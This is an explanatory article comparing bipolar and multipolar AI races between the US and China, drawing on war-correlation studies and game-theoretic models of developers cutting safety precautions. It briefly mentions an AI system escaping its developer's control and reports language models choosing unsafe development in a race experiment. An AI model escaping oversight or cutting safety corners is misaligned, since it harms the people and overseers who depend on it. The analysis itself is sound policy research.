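On the other hand, a state whose AI can be used against every rival may need to match only the strongest of them. If four powers reasoned like this, each would settle at 1.43 units rather than jump to 10, unless they feared that their rivals would pool their efforts. Adding AI powers would then increase the number of frontier programmes but leave each one about the same size.

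Richardson's equation may also not hold for AI. Richardson assumed that a large stock of arms slows further growth, but if AI systems help to build better AI systems, a larger stock could speed it up. Smith cites the economists Brito and Intriligator, who argued that Richardson's approach no longer applies to military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition makes the next more productive. There may then be two resting points, one with few arms and one with many, and an arms-control agreement might move states from the higher to the lower. Deutsch and Singer concede in a footnote that their argument leaves out any radical change in the effectiveness of weapons. AI would be such a change if it turns out to be as important militarily as many governments believe.

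Officials have limited time, however many computing clusters their country has. An analyst in Beijing who has to follow developers in five rival countries will probably spend less time on each American product launch, and may be less likely to see one as a deliberate move by Washington. That would reduce one kind of overreaction that AI makes more likely. But the analyst would also have less time to notice that a developer was training something dangerous.

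### Ties in chips, research and trade

The argument from cross-cutting ties applies whenever states oppose each other on some issues and rely on each other for others, whether or not a weapon can be divided among rivals. The American and Chinese sides have many such ties, but some are much stronger than others.

Chips are the most important case for AI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, although ASML went on selling China older types for years afterwards. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large makers of memory chips, have big factories in China. All three companies would lose a great deal from a complete break with China, so their governments have a reason to argue against one. But the most advanced machines, which matter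 most to frontier AI, were the first to be cut off.

Research links have lasted better, partly because they do not need a government's consent. Engineers in each country read the other's papers, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A safety technique discovered in one country can therefore reach the other quickly, but so can an advance in capability, so officials on both sides may see this exchange as a leak. Research links also bind countries less than the ties Deutsch and Singer had in mind, because an American engineer who downloads a Chinese model owes its developer nothing, and Washington does not have to moderate its policy to keep such models available.

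General trade comes closest to that description. Australia, Japan and South Korea are American allies and founding members of Pax Silica, but China is Australia's largest trading partner and one of the largest for the other two. All three want American protection and Chinese customers, so they have reason to limit the rivalry. This may help explain why Pax Silica's founding declaration does not mention China, though trade with China did not stop them from joining.

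China has used some of these links to apply pressure. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers in several American-allied countries need as much as American ones do. Such restrictions can divide an opposing coalition, as Wayman warned, but they can also persuade its members that they depend too much on China. Pax Silica's emphasis on minerals suggests that many of them were persuaded.

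The ties that remain could moderate hostility between governments and so make each less desperate to get ahead. But these ties can do little about competition within a country, such as between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Doubts about the long run, and a middle position

Deutsch and Singer judged tight bipolar systems to be substantially less stable than multipolar ones, in both the short run and the long run, but they did not think a multipolar system would last either. In their model, even a multipolar system run on balance-of-power principles eventually destroys itself, because its members are eliminated one after another. They cite the Italian city-states, which fell in number from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 by 1527.

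In 1964, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer hoped that if governments could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons, a shift towards several powers might gain time to find a more dependable basis for world order. They wanted more independent powers without more nuclear arsenals. The equivalent for AI would be more states able to act independently, without each having a frontier AI programme. Someone who favours multipolarity because it would spread frontier development to many countries is asking for something closer to what Deutsch and Singer hoped to prevent.

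According to Haas's *International Subsystems* (1970), the political scientist Richard Rosecrance saw advantages and drawbacks in both bipolar and multipolar systems in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future* (1966). He thought that with two poles, there are many crises, every issue becomes political, and the leading powers are so eager to expand that they will go to the brink of war. With several, states are less preoccupied with any one rival and there are fewer arms races, but there are more conflicts and their outcomes are harder to predict.

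Waltz welcomed the crises and the lack of peripheries in a bipolar world, whereas Rosecrance considered it a drawback that the two states would have no neutral ground between them. Rosecrance recommended a "bi-multipolar" arrangement that would combine the best features of bipolar and multipolar systems.

Rosecrance also believed that détente was impossible between two poles. Yet within six years the United States and the Soviet Union, still by far the two strongest powers, had signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons. According to Wayman, the alliances around them had loosened by then. This suggests that the division into two camps had been a greater obstacle to détente than the dominance of two powers, although fear of nuclear war and the cost of the arms race also pushed both governments towards an agreement.

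Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) judged that the world was entering a period of "unbalanced multipolarity" and found little evidence that this was worse for American interests than the alternatives. This judgement is about power in general, which may already be spreading while frontier AI remains concentrated in two countries. If so, India, Brazil or the European Union could have enough economic and diplomatic weight to disagree with both Washington and Beijing without training its own frontier system.

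## What does the record of wars show?

Political scientists have tested these theories against the record of wars, in one case as far back as 1495. Wayman's study is the most useful for comparing two blocs with several powers, because he measured the concentration of power separately from the tightness of alliances. He found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, which fits Waltz's argument. He also found that in the twentieth century tighter alliances went with more war, which fits Deutsch and Singer's argument.

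### Concentrated power and smaller wars

Wayman used the Correlates of War project, which collects figures on wars, alliances and national capabilities. He compared the state of the major powers at five-year intervals with the amount of war in the five years after each reading. He measured war in nation-months, so a war in which three states fought for ten months would count as 30. He settled his hypotheses before he looked at the data, which makes it less likely that he shaped the theory to fit the data.

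By Wayman's test, power was multipolar for 34 per cent of the period and bipolar for the rest. Three-quarters of the wars in the multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those in the bipolar years were small. The pattern weakened but persisted when he moved the dividing lines. Only 27 per cent of the wars began in multipolar years, so wars were roughly 40 per cent more frequent under bipolarity, although he judged the difference too small to rule out chance.

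About 100 of the 150 years were bipolar by this test, and at most 20 of those were during the Cold War. Many of the others were in the nineteenth century, when Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia were all major powers and no two of them resembled the later superpowers. Wayman's definition of bipolarity also requires hostility, but he had no data on it. His result is therefore better evidence that wars stay small when power is concentrated than that they stay small when there are two self-sufficient enemies.

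### Tight alliances and more war

For the twentieth century, Wayman found a correlation of −0.56 between changes in how spread out alliances were and changes in the amount of war. When alliances became more spread out, war usually declined. The correlation accounts statistically for just under a third of the variation in changes in war, so most of that variation had other sources.

In the nineteenth century, when alliances loosened over five years, the next five tended to bring more war (a correlation of 0.31), whereas in the twentieth century they tended to bring less (−0.48). Wayman suggests, though he could not test it, that nineteenth-century governments responded to rising hostility by leaving their blocs so that they would have a choice of allies if war came. Hostility could then have produced both the loose alliances and the wars, even if loose alliances themselves had a calming effect.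 If he is right, a large number of uncommitted states is not always a good sign, since some may be staying uncommitted because they expect a conflict.

The twentieth-century result also rests on only about a dozen measurements. Alliances were tightest just before the First World War and during the Cold War, and only the first of these periods ended in a general war. Wayman does not list the years before the Second World War among the tightest.

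### Different poles, different wars

The political scientist Michael Haas had already compared systems of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii in *International Subsystems*. He concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Wayman regards this as the opposite of what he himself found, and objects that Haas may have classified whole systems as bipolar or multipolar by impression, without making clear whether he was judging power or alliances.

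Haas and Wayman also measured different things. Haas found that bipolar wars were longer, while Wayman measured wars in nation-months, which count each month once for every state fighting. A 20-month war between two states adds up to 40 nation-months, while a six-month war among eight states adds up to 48. Bipolar wars could therefore be longer and still smaller by Wayman's measure. Haas and Wayman do disagree about how often wars happen, but Wayman's result on that question was not statistically significant.

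Haas's multipolar systems may also have had more wars simply because they contained more states that could fight. He used factor analysis, which groups variables that rise and fall together, and found multipolarity in the same group as the number of member states and the incidence of war.

Changing the definition of a pole can even reverse a result. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose work Wayman discusses, counted clusters among all states instead of major powers alone. He found that in the twentieth century, a shift towards more clusters was correlated with more war in the next five years, at 0.52. By his method, the 1950s were among the four decades with the most scattered alliances, partly because the number of independent countries was growing. Wayman's method shows alliances in that decade as more bipolar than at any time since the Napoleonic Wars. Wayman also compared his index with eight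 published ones and found that some of them moved in opposite directions.

### Five centuries of great-power war

A longer record should help because it contains more than one rivalry between two leading powers. In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) reports an average of about one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries, but only three such wars in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War. He had examined polarity in *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (1985), and other researchers have since tested his definition of polarity alongside their own.

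*A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama thesis, attributes the contradictory results of earlier work to incompatible definitions and tests several of those definitions using a single research design. It found that systems with one dominant power were the most peaceful, followed by those with two and then those with several. Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, compared Waltz's theory with George Modelski's theory of long cycles of global leadership and noted that both treat a system of several powers as the least stable.

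The ranking in the thesis supports Waltz over Deutsch and Singer on power. But it compares one distribution of power with another, while the fear in an AI race is often about the shift from one to the other, when one state is pulling ahead and its rival has to decide whether to wait.

Ted Hopf's study of the sixteenth century is less favourable to Waltz. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Hopf compared 1495–1521, when Europe had several leading powers, with 1521–1559, when it had two, and found that wars were about as frequent in both periods. Hopf argues that this was because the balance between attack and defence had hardly changed. If he is right, whether AI makes attacking easier may matter more than how many powers have it.

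The five-century record also provides fewer independent tests than its length suggests. In *War in the modern great power system* (2014, first published in 1983), Levy found that a new war was most likely while another was already under way, so ten wars in one generation can't be counted as ten separate tests. There has also been only one bipolar system with nuclear weapons, and studying earlier centuries can't add more.

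### Trade and institutions since 1949

Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2014), in *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System*, tested a modified version of Wayman's alliance measure against a broader one. For the broader measure, they linked states in a network by trade, shared membership of international organisations and shared democracy, and calculated how far the network split into separate clusters. They counted new violent disputes between states from 1949 to 2000, from skirmishes to full-scale war.

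In one set of models, looser alliances among the great powers at first went with fewer disputes. A one-point rise on the alliance measure went with about half the expected rate (coefficient −0.726). When Cranmer and colleagues added the broader measure, the coefficient shrank to −0.167 and was no longer statistically significant. But this was a weak test of alliances, because the alliance measure had the same value in 41 of the 53 years.

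The broader measure predicted disputes much better. Greater division in the network was followed by more new disputes over the next several years, but more disputes did not predict more division later. We would expect this pattern if division causes conflict, but it is not proof. Trade and international organisations accounted for most of the division, and democracy for very little.

Pax Silica and WAICO are more like these links than like the defence pacts that Wayman counted. If trade and institutions split into American and Chinese halves, Cranmer and colleagues' result would be a reason to worry even without a new military alliance. But AI supply chains are only part of world trade, and a split confined to them might barely change the overall measure.

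Signed agreements may also be a poor guide to which states are friendly. *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* found less conflict where states voted and spoke alike at the United Nations. But ties through cooperation agreements were either unrelated to conflict or associated with more of it. Governments may sign agreements to manage issues they already disagree about.

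### Did the alliances cause the wars?

Governments look for allies when they expect trouble. A threatened state may find an ally and still be attacked. A researcher might then conclude that the alliance led to the war, although the threat caused both. A researcher could also make the opposite error and credit an alliance with deterring an attack that nobody was planning.

Wayman knew about this problem and wrote that a good test would need variables that cause alliances but not war. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell 2019) used infant mortality as such a variable. Campbell reasoned that a government under pressure to spend more on public services may rely on allies for part of its defence, while infant deaths give no other state a reason to attack. He included infant mortality in a joint model of alliances and disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2000.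 In the models that predicted best, defence pacts neither deterred attacks nor provoked them.

Infant mortality may not be as separate from war as the method requires, because poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways. Campbell tries to address this by controlling for income and recent civil war. His main analysis tests whether a pact protects or endangers a particular state, which is narrower than whether two camps endanger everyone, but he reports that a separate analysis of the whole international system produced consistent results.

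This seriously challenges the view that tight alliances cause war. It suggests that Pax Silica and WAICO could be symptoms of the rivalry between the United States and China, in which case persuading states to leave them would do little to reduce the danger.

### If Wayman is right

If tight alliances do make war more likely, the policy options are fairly narrow. Other countries can do little in the short term about the American and Chinese lead in frontier AI, but they can decide how closely to align with either leader, and the leaders can decide how much to demand of them.

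Wayman drew a similar conclusion for the Cold War. He wanted governments to encourage diverse alignments and to discourage large transfers of weapons technology that might end the dominance of the two superpowers. American chip export controls are consistent with his advice on technology transfers when they keep frontier AI capability from spreading, but gathering other states into an American camp goes against his advice on alignments.

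The San Francisco Declaration combines the two, since its signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies as members of an American-led group, but a country can do one without the other. The Netherlands could keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and still work with Chinese researchers on AI safety, or support a Chinese proposal at the United Nations. On Wayman's evidence, that would be safer than following Washington on every issue.

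### What war data leave out

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The laboratory was part of a weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran during its rivalry with the West, but Wayman's data measure war in nation-months, so they don't include these deaths. A period could therefore be the most peaceful in the data even if it had the worst record of accidents. The data would also exclude an AI system's escape from its developer's control, unless governments went to war over it.

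Nation-months are also a poor measure of very fast wars. If two states destroyed each other's cities in an afternoon and then stopped fighting, the war would count as two nation-months at most, while a year-long border conflict between them would count as 24.

Researchers would need a record of accidents under both arrangements to test whether two blocs have more technological accidents than several powers. Such a record is hard to compile because governments conceal accidents, as the Soviet Union did when it blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on tainted meat. Frontier AI has a short history, and the same two countries have led for most of it, so there is no multipolar period to compare with the present.

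## Do more competitors mean less safety work?

Since there has been no multipolar period of AI development to study, researchers have built mathematical models of an AI race. These models can show whether competitors who behave in a given way take fewer precautions when there are more of them, and which assumption produces that result. They can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. A team can be a company, a national project or a whole bloc. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a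 disaster, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses if a rival wins safely instead. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. When m is low, teams differ little in capability compared with what they can gain by skipping precautions. If m is 0.5, for instance, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, twice the largest possible difference in capability.

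### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader has 0.45, the runner-up has 0.40, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, its score is 0.25. The runner-up can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.15. Winning this way is worth almost 0.15 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, so the runner-up lowers its safety level and overtakes the leader.

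If the leader chooses 0.1 instead, the runner-up has to go below 0.05 to win. Letting the leader win is worth 0.05 to the runner-up, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

More generally, if the leader is ahead by d, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − d. Undercutting the leader this way is worthwhile if s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

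The number of teams matters because it affects the lead. The capabilities of n teams cut the range from 0 to m into n + 1 pieces with an average length of m/(n+1), and the leader's margin over the runner-up is one of those pieces. As long as m is no larger than e, the leader's average safety is that length divided by e, which gives:

chance of disaster = 1 − m / (e(n + 1))

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. With m and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 86 per cent with six. These percentages, like the others below, are illustrations of the model, not predictions. They are high because the example makes haste count for more than skill. When m is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to take every precaution, and the formula gains an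 extra term, but more teams still mean more risk.

Extra teams do harm here only because they make it likely that somebody is close behind the leader. Ten teams with one well ahead would be safer than two evenly matched teams. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese developer could therefore matter more than the number of developers.

The model also assumes that each new team brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) instead models competitors that divide a fixed pool of resources, and it also finds that fragmentation moves resources towards speed.

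### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also work out two cases in which the teams know less. In one, no team knows even its own capability. They think this is close to the position of real AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the task is. Every team then chooses the same safety level, m/(en), or full safety if m is at least en.

Adding teams reduces safety in this case too, but for a different reason. A small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut harms the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams.

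In the other case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams then take fewer precautions than strong ones. With m and e at 0.5, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 88% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 86% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but there are exceptions. Armstrong and colleagues report the main one, which arises when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If m is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners when they don't know their rivals' capability, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If the same teams all knew one another's capability, going from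 two to five would raise the risk from 10 to 22 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues say that extra teams "certainly worsen" matters at low capability, but their formula has another exception. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is below one-seventh, going from two teams to three slightly lowers the risk. When no team knows anything, extra teams leave the risk at zero if m is large enough for all of them to take full precautions.

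These exceptions arise only if skill matters far more than haste in developing the technology, or if competitors hardly mind losing. President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins does not suggest that he would hardly mind losing.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know everything about each other are in more danger than two that know nothing. Waltz, by contrast, thought that each side's ability to judge the other's strength was an advantage of a two-power world. Secrecy is not an obvious remedy, however, because it can also hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach, according to Armstrong and colleagues.

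### Merging six teams into two blocs

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They also list joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. Both suggestions make sense when rivals from opposite sides merge. In a two-bloc race, teams would merge with others on their own side, which could make them more hostile to the other side.

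The paper does not calculate this case, so the figures here are this reference's own, based on the formula for teams that know everyone's capability. Six teams with m and e at 0.5 have an 86 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose they form two blocs of three, and each bloc races with the capability of its best member.

Setting n to 2 gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster, which is too low because it treats each bloc as a single random team. Two random teams are often far apart, but the best of three teams and the best of three others are both likely to be strong, so the gap between them tends to be smaller. The six teams' capabilities divide the range from 0 to 0.5 into seven pieces averaging 0.071. The rival bloc's best team comes second overall with a probability of 60 per cent, third with 30 per cent and fourth with 10 per cent, so the leading bloc is ahead by an average of 1.5 pieces,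 or 0.107. Dividing by an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.21 and a 79 per cent chance of disaster.

The merger therefore helps if enmity stays the same. But if enmity doubles to 1, the safety level falls to 0.11 and the chance of disaster rises to 89 per cent, which is worse than with six separate teams.

When 2k teams merge into two blocs of k, the average lead grows by a factor of 2k/(k+1). The merger lowers the risk only if enmity rises by less than that. The factor is always below two, so a doubling of enmity outweighs the merger however many teams take part. (This again holds only while m is no larger than e.)

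| Teams before the merger | Separate teams, enmity 0.5 | Two blocs, enmity 0.5 | Two blocs, enmity 1 | Enmity at which the merger stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 87% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 86% | 79% | 89% | 0.75 |
| 12 | 92% | 87% | 93% | 0.86 |

The result depends on how hostile the teams were at the start. The model caps enmity at 1, so six teams that start at 0.7 cannot reach 1.05, the level at which a merger would stop lowering the risk. In a race that is already bitter, merging lowers the risk almost regardless of how it affects relations. The exception would be two blocs that each preferred a disaster to the other's success, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not model.

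They also assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. An American developer would probably rather lose to another American company than to a Chinese one, and the US government would almost certainly prefer that too. If enmity varies, the leader has to divide its lead over each rival by that rival's enmity towards it and keep its safety below the smallest result.

Suppose an American developer is 0.06 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.3, and 0.12 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.9. The domestic rival would allow it a safety level of 0.20, but the Chinese rival would allow only 0.13. Merging the two American companies would not change this limit, because the Chinese rival sets it. If both rivals had an enmity of 0.5, the domestic rival would set the limit, at 0.12, and the merger would raise it to 0.24.

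Competitors can also reduce enmity deliberately. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which competitors promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less. Suppose two blocs with an enmity of 1 each pledge half the prize to causes that both like fairly well, so that each would mind the donation only a fifth as much as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, effective enmity falls to 0.56. In the example of two three-member blocs, the chance of disaster drops from 89 to 81 per cent, which is lower than for six separate teams without a pledge. Bova and colleagues had companies in mind, and they admit that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. It is even harder to see who would enforce the promise against a government.

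In the merger calculation, each bloc is exactly as capable as its best member. A real merger might make a bloc more capable by pooling talent and chips, or less capable by wasting them.

### When one careless team is enough

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams work out their best choice exactly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which teams copy whoever is doing well, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternatives.

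In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them and moves faster. Every team earns a small payment each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A careless team risks a setback in which it loses everything. Some teams are conditionally careful, meaning they start out careful but stop if a rival was careless in the previous round.

If the prize is large and close, it almost entirely determines the result. A careful team gets a share of the prize, 1/N with N teams, only if all the other teams are careful too. A careless team splits the prize with any other careless teams, or takes all of it if there are none. Summed over every possible mix of rivals, the careful strategy earns 1/N of a prize, while the careless one earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N prizes, multiplied by its speed advantage and its chance of avoiding a setback. The careful strategy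 spreads more easily only if its total is larger.

If careless teams are one and a half times as fast, the risk of a setback has to be above these levels:

| Teams in the race | Setback risk above which careful behaviour spreads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 12 | 98% |

Han and colleagues give the figures for two and five teams, and the other two follow from their formula. When the risk is above 33 per cent, all the teams would be better off if everyone were careful, however many teams there are. But more competitors make the group less likely to reach that outcome. What is best for the group conflicts with what it is likely to do at risks from 33 to 78 per cent with two teams, and from 33 to 94 per cent with five.

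The result comes from the assumption that a single careless team can take the whole prize. A larger group is more likely to include a careless team. The result changes little if a disaster also hurts the careful teams when the prize is close, because a careful team that faces a careless one has already lost the prize.

This model does not include enmity, so a merger from twelve teams to two looks purely beneficial even if it would make the two remaining teams more hostile to each other.

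"Better off" also refers only to the teams in the race. This matters most when the prize is distant and teams depend on what they earn each round. Han and colleagues give them a fixed market to share, worth 4 per round in their main example, while precautions cost each team 1. If nobody detects careless teams, two teams earn more when both are careful than when both are careless only if the setback risk is above 50 per cent. With three teams, the risk must be above 75 per cent, and four careful teams would earn nothing. Adding teams therefore makes carelessness the better outcome over a wider range of risks by the model's standard, but a government that cared about people outside the industry would have no reason to accept that standard.

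Both models also assume that every team competes with every other on the same terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the teams from Han and colleagues' model in networks, so that each competed only with its neighbours. When every team had the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. When a few teams had many neighbours and most had few, careless behaviour became much less common. Their networks had between 100 and about 1,000 members, so the finding may not apply to a handful of frontier developers. But it suggests that a race with a few very well-connected competitors could be safer than the number of competitors alone would lead us to expect.

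### People and language models as players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this race. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more each round. It also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The players did not know when the race would end.

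Behaviour did not clearly differ between the two higher levels of risk. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind, while players who were ahead were more careful. These patterns came from exploratory analyses rather than the tests Fernández Domingos and Han had planned. They fit the idea that close races are dangerous, but every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't show what adding a third would change.

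*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) gave the same game to language models and added races with three, four and five players. Unsafe choices did not become steadily more common as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose unsafe development in 16 per cent of its decisions with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent.

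Pham and colleagues rightly warn against treating this as a test of group size. The larger races had no matching two-player version, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. The payments also changed with group size. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 0.33 per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five. A model that became less careful in a larger group might have been reacting to the lower pay.

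The models also probably didn't always understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could update the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. In other races, the researchers told models how cautious or bold to be. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between group sizes. The experiment is therefore little help in deciding whether two competitors are safer than five.

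### When states would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would stop work on superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state is more likely to win if it races while the other pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whichever of them caused it.

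The paper illustrates two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower one, its formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1). If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other does not. In between, each state does what it expects the other to do.

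Roussel and colleagues' model differs less from Armstrong and colleagues' than it seems to. Roussel and colleagues present the possibility that C exceeds 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, who never let a disaster be worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. But in both models, a competitor's choice depends on how much it would lose if its rival won, compared with how much it would lose in a disaster. Enmity is the ratio of these two losses, or W/(1 + C) in Roussel and colleagues' terms. Two equal states can then sustain a pause if enmity is below about 0.39, and will pause unconditionally if it is below about 0.10. Anything that makes losing control of AI look worse lowers enmity in this sense, even if the two governments dislike each other as much as before.

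Whether more competitors mean less safety work depends on how a model treats a shared catastrophe. In the pre-emption model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out when players compare their options, however many players there are.

Roussel and colleagues do not test races with more than two states. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' results, they expect that a moratorium could hold in fewer cases if more states were racing. Extending their formula to several equally capable states, again this reference's own calculation, supports that expectation. With six states, a catastrophe would have to be about 3.3 times as bad as winning is good before a joint pause could hold, compared with 1.6 times for two states.

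Merging those six states into two equal blocs would make a pause easier to sustain only if it multiplied enmity by less than 1.67. This limit is below two for any number of states, as it was for the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Both models assume, among other things, a single winner and a disaster that hurts everyone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

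The states in Roussel and colleagues' model also decide only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can respond to each other over time. When the companies are level, both pause unless their systems are too far beyond what they know how to make safe, in which case they race. They are more likely to hold back if safety research moves quickly, if the danger is high, and if they care about future profits. A pause may therefore be easier to start early in a race than late.

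Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single player, although many people inside it have their own goals. If the US government decided a pause was in the national interest, it would still have to stop several American companies that compete with one another as well as with China.

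## Does merging developers into two blocs slow the race or speed it up?

If the United States merged its AI companies into a single project, the government would have only one organisation to stop when it wanted a pause. That project would probably be faster than any of the separate companies, because it could train on all of their chips together. Whether merging leaves more or less time for safety work depends on how much faster the project is and how the leading bloc uses that speed.

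### How a merger could slow the race

Inside a merged project, nobody would have to release a system early for fear that another American company would do so first. Researchers could also share safety findings that companies may now hold back because the findings reveal how a system was trained.

A merger might also ease the race with the other bloc by making the leader more secure. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the further the United States is ahead of China, the less reason it has to race. A country with a year's lead can stop for most of that year, when its systems are becoming dangerous, and still finish first, so speeding up early may allow it to slow down later. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can likewise take more precautions the further ahead it is.

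Forethought is less sure that ending competition among Western companies would make much difference. Teams within one project may still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and may win customers with safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

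Having only two competitors does not guarantee that they will be careful either. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Boeing and Airbus were the only two large makers of airliners in that class, and government regulators checked the work of both.

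### What pooled computing power adds

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate it quadruples in about ten months (12 × ln 4 / ln 5 = 10.3). If four equal developers pooled their chips for one training run, they would have the computing power that each would otherwise have reached about ten months later.

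| Equal developers that merge | Months gained if computing power grows fivefold a year | Months gained if it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 13 | 20 |

The gain from merging is larger when growth is slower, because a rival then needs longer to reach the same level on its own. A merger would therefore upset the balance more if the industry had already slowed down.

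Real companies are not equal, and if one of the four already had half of the chips, the merger would only double the chips it could use, a gain of about five months. Forethought also expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. A merger of four equals would gain nothing if the new project used its chips only a quarter as productively as the companies had. But if state money doubled the project's supply of chips, that would add another five months.

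If the other bloc also merges four equal developers, it gains the same ten months. The lead stays the same, but both sides reach dangerous capabilities up to ten months sooner, with less safety research done by then. China could also respond by trying to slow the United States down. Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off most of the advanced chips that a merged American project needed.

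A lead in chips is different from a lead in capability. In a policy paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, the paper estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. If capacity grows fivefold a year, that 25-fold gap equals two years of growth, yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese use of American computing power in data centres abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a cheaper system on the outputs of a better one. Pooling American chips would not stop any of these practices.

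Theft could end a lead. With government help, a single project would probably have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target, and Forethought cannot say which effect is stronger. Some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

### The "entente" and the "suicide race"

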